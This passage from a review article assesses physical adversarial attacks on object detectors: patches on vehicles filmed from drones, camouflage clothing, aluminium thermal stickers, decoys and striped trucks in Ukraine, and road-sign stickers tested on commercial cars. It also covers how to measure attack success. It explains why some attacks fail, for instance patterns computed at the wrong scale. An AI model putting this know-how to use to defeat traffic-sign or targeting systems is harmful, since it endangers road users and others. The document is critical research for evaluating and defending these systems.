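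The team attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. One was trained only on ordinary photographs and detected almost nothing in overhead images, with or without a patch. The other three were trained further, one on satellite images, one on aerial images of cars, and one on drone photographs of a Humvee in the Californian desert. For each version, the team computed a small patch, 160 pixels wide, and a large one, 320 pixels wide. The table gives the digital results on each detector's own kind of image, with mAP first and average recall second.

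| Further training | No patch | Small, random | Small, computed | Large, random | Large, computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.11 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| Aerial images of cars | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Drone images of a Humvee | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.14 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

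The patches affected each detector differently. On the aerial images of cars, the large patch hid nearly every vehicle from the detector, though a random patch of the same size also cut recall by more than a third. On the Humvee images, both computed patches reduced performance mainly by producing false boxes. The satellite detector was poor even without a patch, with an mAP of 0.05, compared with 0.22 for the baseline model in the competition that the images came from.

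The false boxes appeared because Hartnett and colleagues used a program designed to raise the detector's total error, which includes false detections as well as missed objects. The Adelaide program was designed to lower the highest objectness score in the picture, which hides cars. Hartnett's team knew that their patch would not hide the Jeep, but they fixed it to the roof because the moving Jeep carried it past many different backgrounds. They also laid patches on the ground along the route.

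They then looked for frames in which the detector drew a false box inside a patch or missed a nearby vehicle. They found none with any printout they tried, including sheets 4 feet (1.2 metres) square. In two of the three examples they show, the satellite version of the detector labels the Jeep a truck or a haul truck, as if the patch were not there. In the third it labels the Jeep a building, which the team attributed to the close-up view rather than the patch.

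The team judged the result by eye. The paper does not report how often each detector found the Jeep with and without a patch, or how the scores changed. If a patch had lowered a score from 0.9 to 0.67, as may have happened with the white car in Adelaide, the box would have stayed on the screen and the team would have recorded no effect. The results of the two trials may therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest.

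### Why the desert patches failed

The team first suspected a printing error, so they photographed two of the patches close up with a phone. The satellite version of the detector drew many false boxes in both pictures and none on a picture of a blank white wall, so the printed patterns still had some effect at close range. It drew no false boxes in a phone picture of the Jeep with several patches attached. A patch pasted digitally into a frame of the desert footage worked, so the desert background was not the cause either.

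The remaining explanations are the size of the patch in the image, the light and the imaging. Hartnett and colleagues think size was the main problem, and their arithmetic is persuasive. Each pixel in the satellite images covers 0.3 metres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents an object 160 × 0.3 = 48 metres across. The largest printed sheet was 1.2 metres across, about 40 times smaller in each direction. The aerial images of cars have 0.15 metres per pixel, so the patch for those should have been 24 metres across, 20 times the width of the largest sheet.

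The drone was much closer to the ground than a satellite, which made up for some of this, though how much depends on the lens. With the field of view that Shrestha and colleagues gave their simulated drone camera, and an image 1,920 pixels wide, a 1.2-metre sheet seen from 120 metres would be about 11 pixels across. The program had designed the pattern at 160 pixels, so the detector would have received it at roughly a fifteenth of that width, with nearly all of its detail averaged away.

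A far smaller change defeated the patch on screen. In the example the team show, shrinking either the patch or the whole image to 89.5% of its size removed the effect completely. At that scale, a 160-pixel patch is 143 pixels wide, a reduction that a drone produces by climbing a few metres.

The software the team used offers expectation over transformation, which is meant to prevent this, but they used it for only one of their eight patches, the small one for satellite images, and only to vary its size. That patch did no better. It was computed at sizes from half to double the original, or 80 to 320 pixels, so like the others it had never been computed at anything near 11 pixels. We can therefore infer very little from its failure about how a patch designed for the right size would have performed.

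### An overstated threat or a weak attack

The team conclude that adversarial patches may be harder to use in practice than earlier work suggested. They acknowledge that they had little computing power and staff time, and they do not claim that no physical attack could work. The table compares the main conditions of the two trials.

| | Adelaide | Mojave Desert |
|---|---|---|
| Camera height | 40 and 60 metres | mostly about 120 metres |
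| Images used to compute the patches | the same street and car park | other places, from satellites, aircraft and drones |
| Aim of the calculation | lower the objectness score | raise the detector's total error |
| Random changes during the calculation | size, angle, brightness, contrast, noise | size only, for one of eight patches |
| Random pattern printed as a control | no | no |
| Outcome measured | average score | visible change in the boxes |

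Almost every difference favours the Adelaide attackers, and there is strong evidence that the attack in the desert was weak. The desert pattern stops working when it shrinks by a tenth, and it was probably used at a small fraction of its intended size, so its failure was to be expected. The desert trial is good evidence that a patch computed for one kind of image will not work when somebody prints it on whatever paper is available and flies a different camera over it, but it does little to show that a competent opponent could not do better.

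There is still some support for the view that the threat is overstated. The desert team used a respected published method and standard software, as many real attackers would. The Adelaide team had advantages that few attackers would have in wartime, above all hundreds of pictures of the target area taken from where the enemy's camera would be. Even then, the scores for two of their three cars in the car park fell by half or less. Hartnett and colleagues conjecture that no amount of resources would produce a patch that works across a wide range of real conditions. They also point out that an adversarial patch has to beat ordinary camouflage and decoys to be worth the trouble, a comparison neither team made.

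Another day of filming could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers could compute a patch from the desert footage, at the size a Jeep's roof appears from 120 metres, then fly the same routes with that patch, a random sheet and a bare roof. If the computed patch still did no better than the random sheet, the desert team's broad conclusion would be much easier to accept. For now, the two trials are compatible. A patch can lower the scores of real cars from 40 metres, and less reliably from 60, when it is fitted to the detector, the place and the camera, yet have no visible effect from 120 metres when it is fitted to none of the actual filming conditions.

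### Clothing filmed from a drone

The most recent full-size trial from the air used a person rather than a vehicle as its target. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed a pattern for a long-sleeved shirt and trousers, using penalties to push it towards military colours such as jungle green and desert yellow. During the calculation, they varied the wearer's pose and size in the image, the viewing direction and the lighting.

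The digital results are strong. The table gives the share of images in which each detector missed the person, for the version of the pattern computed on Faster R-CNN.

| Detector | Failed to find the person |
|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 93.0% |
| Mask R-CNN | 95.6% |
| FCOS | 95.6% |
| RetinaNet | 89.7% |
| SSD | 78.4% |
| YOLOv8 | 66.1% |
| YOLOv9 | 56.3% |
| YOLOv3 | 40.3% |

Older computed patterns fooled Faster R-CNN in only 3% to 43% of images, so the detector could usually find people in unusual clothes. Keeping the person's size fixed during the calculation cut the success rate against Faster R-CNN from 93% to 59%, which fits the suspicion that the desert patches failed because their calculation did not account for changes in scale. Results were less dependable on detectors that were not used to compute the pattern. A second version, computed on YOLOv8, fooled YOLOv9, a later member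 of the same family, in only 13.6% of images.

In the outdoor test, a drone filmed one person wearing the printed clothes in different poses and from different distances. Yan and colleagues plot success rates for five detectors and conclude that the pattern stays effective in the real world. The test's design gives only limited support for that conclusion. They do not report the drone's height, and nobody wore ordinary clothes or standard camouflage for comparison. They also count every frame in which the detector misses the person as a success, including any in which the drone was too far away for the detector to find anybody. Most other testers exclude targets that the detector misses without the attack, but this test produced no footage that could identify them.

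The viewing angles were also limited, since the calculation used cameras between 2 and 18 degrees above the horizontal. At 18 degrees, a drone 100 metres from the wearer is only about 31 metres up, and its camera captures the front, back or sides of the clothes. From directly overhead, it would capture mainly the head and shoulders. The newest of the five detectors in the outdoor test was YOLOv8, from 2023. The test did not include the YOLOv9 model that resisted the pattern better on screen.

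### Stickers on real cars, with a control

*Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* reports a much better controlled trial, though the attack targets a thermal camera. The team built a computer model of a car with realistic infrared properties, used it to compute the shapes of the stickers, and cut the stickers from aluminium. Bare metal gives off far less heat radiation than paint at the same temperature, so the stickers change the car's thermal image without lamps or power. The team then filmed two real Mercedes A200L cars at various angles and distances.

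Faster R-CNN missed the car with the computed stickers 91.49% of the time, compared with 6.21% for a car with randomly shaped stickers and 0.66% for a car with no stickers. The computed shapes therefore added about 85 percentage points to the miss rate, and hardly any of the result can have come from simply putting metal on the bodywork. Neither of the 2022 trials showed that attaching paper sheets had a similarly small effect by itself.

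The result gives good reason to doubt that a thermal camera solves the problem of printed patterns, but it comes from one model of civilian car and one family of detector. A tank with a hot engine deck, exhaust and running gear has a very different thermal image, and mud or rain on the aluminium would change how much heat it radiates.

### Consumer drones that follow an umbrella

In all of these trials, the attacker had access to a detector's internals, at least for computing the pattern. *FlyTrap* (2025) includes flights against three consumer drones whose internals the team did not have. These drones can lock onto a person and follow them. Such a drone estimates its distance partly from how large the person appears, so if its tracker identifies a small part of a pattern as the whole target, the drone flies closer. The attacker carries the pattern on an umbrella and tries to draw the drone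 close enough to catch with a net.

One of the printed umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, even though its transfer rate between different tracking models in earlier tests was only 18.2%, the highest of the set. Its pattern contained a roughly human-like shape. In recordings from a DJI Mini 4 Pro, the tracker locks onto a small area inside the umbrella. However, the umbrella is a large object at close range, and a follow-me camera differs from a detector searching a wide area for vehicles. *FlyTrap* is best read as evidence that keeping a model secret does not guarantee protection at short distances for systems that react to what they track.

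### Patterns on the ground and other recent work

Since the Adelaide strips, researchers have continued to study patterns placed around the target, mainly for hiding aircraft. *Dual Ensemble Enhanced Physical Attacks on Aerial Detection* (2025) divides a background patch into two parts and computes each against a pair of detectors, so that the patch does not depend on the weaknesses of a single model. *Background Attack Based on Visual Concealment for Remote Sensing Object Detection* (2025) adapts the pattern to its surroundings and reports better results than earlier methods in digital and physical settings.

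"Physical" experiments in this literature may use model aircraft rather than real ones. Lian and colleagues, from the same university in Xi'an as both of these papers, used models in their 2022 benchmark and described the physical experiments as "proportionally scaled". The distinction matters especially for background patterns, because on a tabletop a researcher can align a printed sheet under a model to the millimetre. The full-size strips in Adelaide are a warning of what may go wrong when people lay the pattern on tarmac, and they covered less than two square metres. A pattern for an airliner or a bomber would have to cover far more ground and stay flat in the wind.

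Vehicle camouflage has the same gap. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) computes a pattern against several detectors at once in the CARLA simulator, then prints it on metallised film and wraps it around a 1:18 model car. The pattern succeeded in 66% to 73% of physical tests, depending on the type of detector. The paper attributes the drop from simulation mainly to differences between CARLA's scenes and real ones.

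## Decoys and camouflage against fielded systems

Armed forces at war hide and imitate equipment by much simpler means than the patterns in the outdoor trials. In Ukraine they have used inflatable tanks, a mock fighter jet, painted outlines, striped paint and old tyres. News reports often describe these as attempts to fool AI, but it is seldom clear whether a trained detector was in use.

### Who or what a decoy fools

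In a strike, a decoy can cause a mistake when a person or program picks out a target in an image, when somebody decides to attack it, or when the weapon has to find it again as it approaches.

Many drones use software only for the last step of an attack. The Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, describes machine vision on Russian and Ukrainian drones as software that memorises an image of a target and locks onto it, even if the target moves. If an operator selects an inflatable tank and the software steers the drone into it, the decoy has fooled the operator, but the software has worked correctly. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, likewise describes Ukraine's AI as helping with tasks such as analysing drone footage, recognising targets and navigating,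 rather than running whole systems.

Some cruise missiles have an image-matching seeker, a camera in the nose that compares the scene with stored pictures of targets. This matching doesn't require a trained model, so a missile that misses a disguised aircraft would be weak evidence about object detectors.

### Tyres on bombers

In autumn 2023, satellite images showed Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Russia's Engels-2 air base with car tyres laid over their wings and fuselages. Some observers thought the tyres were armour against drones. The defence news site TWZ argued that they were more likely meant to confuse image-matching seekers, because Ukraine had recently begun using missiles with infrared seekers, including the Storm Shadow.

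A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave a "classic unclassified example" at a public discussion transcribed in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*. Moore said that if somebody puts tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, published the same day, presented the remark as US military confirmation of its theory.

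The transcript supports a narrower claim. In the passage on tyres, Moore's point was that if retraining a model to handle tyres takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. Moore did not mention Russia, a missile or a seeker, and gave no failure rate. Moore's command was testing computer-vision models at the time, so the remark is good evidence that tyres cause problems for some trained models. It does not establish why Russia used tyres or whether they ever saved a bomber.

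### Painted outlines and darkened ships

At Engels-2, Russia also painted the outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac, next to a real one covered in tyres. A painted submarine with a fake sail (the tower on top of the hull) appeared at a naval base. TWZ inferred from photographs that the outlines were probably meant to draw imaging seekers away from real targets.

TWZ wrote that Russia's navy had blacked out large parts of its Black Sea warships with infrared-suppressing paint, very likely to disguise their outlines from the Storm Shadow missile's automatic target recognition. In the Royal United Services Institute's *Russia is painting dark stripes on its warships*, sea-power researcher Sidharth Kaushal suggests instead that the paint could deceive a person steering an explosive drone boat. The paint could do both, but neither account reports that it has fooled a weapon or an operator.

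### Striped trucks

A trained detector is more likely to have been involved in a case from June 2026. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reported that Russian forces were painting military trucks with vivid stripes as Ukrainian drones attacked supply routes up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of those drones is the US-made Hornet. Its onboard software may identify possible targets in advance, and an operator then confirms or changes them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*. One operator can supervise several drones. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, said that a human always authorises the strike.

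If the stripes work, they do so by keeping the truck off the list of suggestions, so an operator busy with several drones might never look at it. But an operator who does look will probably notice a zebra-striped truck sooner than a green one. Most of Van Etten's computed patches were similarly easy for a detector to spot when it was trained to find them.

Experts told RFE/RL why the paint might work, but nobody has published detection rates for striped and plain trucks. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said the stripes push a truck "out of distribution", meaning it no longer looks like the model's training images. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*, Humphreys adds that any one paint scheme would work only briefly, because the detector's owner would retrain the model on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and the other side would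 then change the paint.

An expert quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a reprinted France 24 article, warned that a system retrained too heavily on one pattern may start flagging lookalikes, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle. Ukraine's drones search roads that civilian and military vehicles share, so a detector overfitted to the stripes could show an operator a delivery van as a target.

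### Dummy jets and tanks

On 26 January 2026, a Russian BM-35 drone hit what looked like an F-16 at Kanatove airfield in central Ukraine. Some Russians celebrated the strike, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16* (2026). The target was a full-size replica. SOFX, a military news site, reports that independent analysts and the Russian drone unit both confirmed this.

The drone had flown about 200 kilometres and hit the object its operators had aimed it at, so any mistake came in choosing the target. Strike footage cannot show whether a drone pilot, an analyst with a satellite image or a detector chose the target, or whether the unit suspected a decoy and attacked anyway.

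Inflatable tanks are more common. The Czech firm InflaTech has supplied Ukraine with inflatable Leopard 2s, and Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukraine’s decoy tanks trick Russian forces* reports that some modern decoys have infrared features and radar reflectors, while others have motorised turrets. Even good decoys can fail if they are badly placed. Business Insider's *Inflatable tanks are being used on battlefields in Ukraine* describes Russian decoys that stood alone in the open with little cover, where a drone with a good camera could easily tell them from real tanks. An analyst would notice that a lone tank in a field makes no military sense, but a detector that responds mainly to the shape inside a bounding box might still report it. Even unconvincing decoys could therefore fill an automatic target list.

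Military experts disagree about how good a decoy has to be. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that medium-quality decoys are good enough against cheap attack drones and weapons that recognise targets automatically, if the force using them also misleads the enemy in other ways. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would waste money because an adversary with advanced algorithms would dismiss it at once. He wanted decoys that also imitate an aircraft's signature and the daily activity around it.

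Neither side of the argument offers measurements, but both may be right about different opponents. An attack drone has one or two sensors and a few seconds to identify a target, while a country with many satellites can image the same airfield every day and notice that a jet never moves and nobody refuels it.

### Claims from the war in Iran

Evidence from Iran is weaker. Press TV's *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (July 2026) claimed that footage of US strikes showed them hitting empty crates, abandoned boats and decoys. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an interest in making the strikes look futile. Even if it identified the objects correctly, footage of an explosion does not show how the US chose the target. Outdated intelligence could lead to a strike on an empty crate as easily as a detection error could.

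Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying*, report that wreckage gives the clearest evidence yet that the United States has used ADM-160s over Iran. The ADM-160 is a small flying decoy that imitates an aircraft on radar to mislead air defences. No image detector was involved, so the case adds no evidence about perception models.

### Tests of decoys under controlled conditions

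A proper test would place real vehicles and decoys at known ranges, run a trained detector on the images and count how many of each it reported. The real vehicles are needed because a detector that misses a decoy at 3 kilometres may also miss tanks at that distance. Nobody appears to have published such a test with false-target rates by range, for visible, thermal or radar images.

In the closest recent trial, in June 2026, the Danish armed forces tested decoys and concealment against radar satellites belonging to ICEYE, a Finnish company. The satellites use synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from microwave echoes. Some decoys were metal and designed to return the same echoes as the real equipment. ICEYE's *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys* says that telling decoys from real targets takes good images, repeated passes from different angles and software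 trained to read radar images. The repeated passes are probably the hardest for a decoy builder to counter, because a radar echo changes with the angle.

ICEYE does not say how many decoys its software recognised, how many it mistook for real targets or whether it flagged any real vehicles as fakes. The company was demonstrating its own product to more than a hundred potential users, so the lack of figures weakens its claim considerably. The Danes took data home to improve their decoys and ICEYE did the same to improve its software, so a repeat of the trial might turn out differently.

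There is indirect evidence that a good replica would fool a visible-light detector. In *Investigating sanitized and controlled image dataset to train deep convolutional neural networks*, Pichler, Hueber and Hennequin (2022) trained a model whose only examples of military vehicles were miniatures. In early results, it could detect and classify real vehicles outdoors. Shape and colour therefore probably account for much of what the model learned, and a full-size replica can copy both. However, the study did not test replicas on a model trained with real vehicles.

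*Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness*, a 2025 pilot study, compared ways of hiding mortar positions at a field site and included decoy positions among the targets. The study used artillery reconnaissance sensors, optical devices and the naked eye for detection, so its results bear on what trained observers can find, not on what a detection model would output.

### Marines and a cardboard box

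In the best-known story of people evading a military detector, Marines did so without paint or patterns. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it from Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA's Squad X programme was developing ways to detect people approaching an infantry squad in towns. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a robot to provide training data for its detection system. On the seventh day, they tried to touch the robot before it detected them.

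All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up behind a fir tree he had stripped.

Scharre quotes a good source, Phil Root, whom DARPA (2019) names as the Squad X programme manager. DARPA's article describes work with Marines at Twentynine Palms, California, but that may have been a different occasion, because a fir tree would be hard to find in that part of the Mojave Desert.

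The Marines' methods exposed different weaknesses. A person under a box barely appears in the image, so even a perfect person detector might detect nobody. To catch them, a system would have to flag a moving box as unusual. The somersaulting Marines presumably stayed in view, but the model failed to recognise them as people because its training data showed people walking and nothing from which it could learn that a rolling shape could be a person too.

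The Marines needed neither a computer nor access to the model's internals, but they had supplied the training data themselves. They therefore knew exactly how little of human movement the system had seen, which most enemies would not. The account doesn't report how often the system detected Marines who simply walked up to it on the seventh day, so readers can't tell how much of the result was due to the box. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not reflect what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved a great deal since. The test is still useful as a warning about test design, because a team that had tried only computed patches on this system would have missed its most obvious weakness.

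### Stickers on road signs and the cars that read them

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the computer security conference NDSS in 2025, tested whether published attacks could stop commercial cars from recognising traffic signs. It provides measurements on complete systems, which the war reports lack, while most of the other experiments tested only a model on its own.

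Researchers borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limit signs, which gave five pairings of car and sign. The team rebuilt three published methods for making stickers that hide a sign from a detector. They had no access to the cars' software, so they generated the stickers using two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They tested each of the 30 combinations of method, detector and pairing in three drives at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised the signs without stickers every time.

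| Method | Success against unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that fooled a car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Average or total | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

The method with the highest published success rate never worked. Two of the six stickers worked against the stop sign on one car, and both succeeded on all three drives. No sticker worked for any other pairing of car and sign, so the overall success rate of 6.7% does not describe any individual car. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the US cars with sign recognition sold in 2023. That estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four.

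### How memory changed the result

The researchers suspected that the cars were storing signs in memory. To check, they displayed a sign to each car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign after 60 seconds.

Memory of this kind makes hiding a sign much harder and faking one much easier. Suppose that the car's approach divides into m stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and that f is the attack's success rate in each stretch:

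chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

An attack that hides a sign has to work in every stretch, while one that plants a false sign has to work in only one. With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, the chance of hiding a sign is about 3% and the chance of planting one is about 97%. Averaging over video frames would give 50% for both.

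Wang and colleagues then applied the formula to printed stickers they had filmed outdoors from up to 30 metres away. These tests used research models whose internals the attacker knew.

| Method for hiding a stop sign | Average over frames | Allowing for memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The average fell from 39.1% to 12.6% against six models the attacker had not used. Another version of SIB plants false stop signs. Allowing for memory, it succeeded 87.6% of the time against the known model and 64.2% against the others.

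The formula probably exaggerates the effect. Multiplying the rates assumes that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next, but the sticker and the light stay the same, so an attack that has worked so far will probably keep working. The results on the real cars also suggest this, since every combination succeeded either three times or not at all.

Memory also does not explain which cars resisted the stickers. The one car without memory withstood all six, and the only car that any sticker fooled had it. Wang and colleagues call memory a potential major factor in the low success rate, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. Differences between the cars' own models and the two public detectors may matter just as much. Part of the drop from 51.6% to 6.7% may also come from a change in scoring, since the earlier papers scored individual frames and this one scored whole drives.

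### From road signs to military targets

The success rates from the car studies do not carry over to military systems. A stop sign has a standard shape, stays in place and faces the camera from a few dozen metres away, whereas trucks seen from a drone vary in shape, can move and appear at different angles and distances. The car researchers also had to guess at the model they were attacking, while an enemy who has captured a drone might compute a pattern using the drone's own model.

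The effect of memory probably carries over in part. A surveillance system that keeps a list of the vehicles it has found also has a memory, so a camouflaged truck has to escape detection on every pass and from every angle, while a decoy needs to fool the system only once to get onto the list. This is some reason to expect more trouble from decoys than from camouflage. Decoys have less of an advantage if the system requires several detections before it reports a target, or if an operator checks each entry. Memory also helps less with trucks than with stop signs, because trucks can move.

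For a military tester, the car with the vulnerable stop-sign reader may be the most useful result. RP2 had transferred to unfamiliar research models less than a fifth of the time, yet one of its stickers fooled this commercially available car on every drive. Testing only the research model or only the other three cars could have led to the wrong conclusion about this one.

### What wartime observation can show

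An enemy's observed practices are a good guide to the methods it will use. Russian forces have put tyres on aircraft and stripes on trucks, and Moore mentioned opponents who cover equipment with tarpaulins or switch to different vehicles. These methods are cheap, and a tester can copy them in an afternoon. A detector meant to find parked aircraft should be tested on some with objects on their wings, whether or not the tyres at Engels-2 worked.

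Battlefield observation cannot show how often decoys work, because nobody has published how many Ukraine has set out, how many drew fire and how many the Russians ignored. Vlad Litnarovych, writing for the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, calls decoys one of Ukraine's most effective battlefield tools, which may be true but cannot be confirmed without those figures. Public footage is also a biased sample, because each side chooses what to release and a decoy that attracts no attack produces no video.

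The reason a target survived is just as hard to establish. A bomber covered in tyres may have survived a year because of the tyres, the base's air defences or Ukraine's choice of other targets.

The most important failures may leave no trace. A crew that destroys a convincing dummy may record it as a destroyed tank. When a detector misses a striped truck, no box appears on the screen. The force operating the detector could find some of these misses by saving the images in which it reported nothing and having people search a random sample.

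## How to compare attack rates from different tests

Testers know how many vehicles are in the scene and can count how many the attack causes the detector to miss, but few published tests report that count. Instead, they might report a 95% fall in mAP, a 70% fall in objectness, or a 5% success rate. These percentages measure different things, so all three could describe an attack that hides one vehicle in twenty, even though the first looks much stronger than the last.

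### Three percentages and what they leave open

Two attacks can cut mAP by similar amounts but differ widely in how many vehicles they make the detector miss. Van Lier and colleagues' overlay cut mAP by 95% in daytime infrared, and recall fell to 0.04. The large patch that Hartnett and colleagues pasted into Humvee images cut mAP by 97%, but recall fell by only about 5%. Their recall figure counts up to 100 boxes per image, including low-scoring ones, so recall may have fallen further for an operator using a score threshold.

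*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows pictures of pedestrians in which mAP drops almost to zero even though the detector has put a box on every person. In some pictures, the detector splits a person into several small boxes, and in others it boxes only the upper body. No box overlaps the person's full outline by the required half, so every box counts as false and every person as missed. The usual attack success rate uses the same overlap test and has the same fault. In practice, a car would still brake if its detector boxed only a pedestrian's upper body, and an operator would probably still look at a box around only a vehicle's turret.

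Cao and colleagues' own measure counts a person as hidden only if no box touches them at all, and an image as a success if it contains at least one hidden person. This measure can reverse a ranking. They computed their patch and one from an older method, T-SEA, on a smaller related detector, then tested both against YOLOv3. The T-SEA patch left mAP at 35.1% and the new one left it at 40.6%, so the T-SEA patch looks stronger. The usual success rate was 56.0% for both. On the stricter measure, the new patch scored 56.7% and the T-SEA patch 47.9%. Scoring whole images also distorts the result, because a picture of five people gives the attack five chances to succeed.

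Woo and Lee computed six patches for the same street, and the one that reduced mAP the most reduced objectness the least. They describe the two measures as consistent, which is true when comparing computed patches with random ones, but not when ranking the computed patches.

A fall in objectness is hard to interpret without the detection threshold. Suppose every car scores 0.9 without a pattern, and the pattern lowers the scores by 70% on average. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses a car if its score falls by more than 44%. If every score falls by 70%, to 0.27, it misses all the cars. If some scores fall to zero and the rest by only 44%, it misses 46% of them. At a threshold of 0.25, a car is still detected if its score falls by 72%, so with the same 70% average the detector could miss none of the cars or as many as 97%.

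A 5% success rate gives the share of targets on which the attack worked. To interpret it, a reader also needs to know how often an ordinary object in the same place would have had the same effect, and how many different vehicles the tester used.

### Counting targets lost per encounter

The attacks could be ranked on one scale if testers reported the share of targets lost, counted once per independent encounter:

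loss rate = encounters in which the attack hides the target / encounters in which the system finds the target without the attack

An encounter is one approach by the sensor to one target, however many frames it records. The attack hides the target if nothing the system reports during that approach would lead an operator to the target. Two encounters are independent if the result of one does not help predict the result of the other once the overall rate is known. A second photograph of the same parked truck is not independent of the first, but an encounter with a different truck on a different day mostly is.

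The tester also has to state the score threshold and the overlap rule. A loose overlap rule suits searching, where a box on half a lorry is enough to make somebody look, but a weapon that steers for the centre of the box may need a stricter one.

The normalised detection rate that Du and colleagues defined is close to this measure. Subtracting it from 1 gives the loss rate per frame instead of per encounter. They also matched boxes to cars at a threshold near zero, which keeps a score for a car even after it has dropped off the operator's list. Readers with those scores for each car and frame could recalculate the losses at another threshold, which they could not do from an average objectness reduction.

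| Published figure | What it is a share of | What a reader needs to convert it |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in mAP | The detector's mAP without the attack | Boxes and scores for every target |
| Fall in objectness | The target's score without the attack | Scores for every target, and the threshold |
| Success rate per frame | Frames in which the detector finds the target without the attack | Which frames belong to one encounter, and how the system combines them |
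| Success rate per image | Images in which the detector finds at least one target | Results for each target |

False targets need a separate count, such as false reports per encounter. Adding them to the missed vehicles would combine two kinds of error in one number, which is the problem with mAP.

### Subtracting the control

In the rendered tests by Shrestha and colleagues, RetinaNet failed in 121 of 2,286 views (5.3%) with the stronger of two decals and in about 78 (3.4%) with the size-matched control. The computed pattern therefore accounts for 1.9 percentage points, or about 43 views.

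Plain subtraction understates an attack when the control is high, because the attack can show an advantage only on vehicles that the control leaves visible. An alternative is:

share of the remaining targets hidden = (attack rate − control rate) / (1 − control rate)

For RetinaNet this hardly changes the result, which is 2.0% instead of 1.9 points. It matters more for CLIPSeg, the word-prompted model. The printable decal defeated CLIPSeg in 43.3% of views and the marking in 32.6%, so the gain is about 11 points, or 16% of the views in which the marking failed. The formula assumes that the decal would also have hidden every vehicle that the marking hid, which may not be true.

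Whether to use the raw or the net rate depends on the decision. Estimating how many decorated trucks a drone will miss requires the raw 5.3%, because it includes misses that an ordinary poster would also have caused. The net rate shows how much the attacker gains by computing a pattern, and therefore whether a defence aimed at computed patterns would help much.

Outdoor trials also need a control because the sensor has to pass twice, and a detector can miss on the second pass what it found on the first. Suppose a detector finds a bare truck on 80% of passes, independently each time. If a tester keeps only the trucks found on the first pass, the detector will miss 20% of them on the second, even if nobody has touched them. Counting those misses as attack successes would give a rate higher than nearly every one that Shrestha and colleagues measured on a detector. A control group of untouched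 trucks selected the same way would have the same miss rate, so subtracting it from the attacked group's rate removes the error.

Small net effects take many trials to confirm. An 80% chance of telling 5.3% from 3.4% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 1,800 independent encounters with the decal and another 1,800 with the control. Matched pairs would reduce the number, but no outdoor trial has had close to that many encounters. Even the rendered test may not have enough independent data. For the printable version of the decal, whose advantage on RetinaNet was 1.7 points, the 95% confidence band around the attack rate included the control rate at every height and angle.

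### How many encounters a trial really contains

A trial with no successes still gives an upper limit on the success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent encounters without a success is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 21 image pairs without a success in the die-cast trial came from seven camera poses and two vehicles. The upper bound on the attack's success rate depends heavily on whether the tester counts image pairs, poses or vehicles.

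| What counts as one encounter | n | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Image pair | 21 | 13.3% |
| Camera pose | 7 | 35% |
| Vehicle | 2 | 78% |

Shrestha and colleagues report the 13.3% figure, but for their rendered tests they calculate uncertainty by vehicle because repeated views of one parked vehicle are not independent. The same reasoning applies to photographs of a toy pickup taken from a fixed camera position.

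The truth probably lies between the extremes. A standard correction for grouped observations is:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

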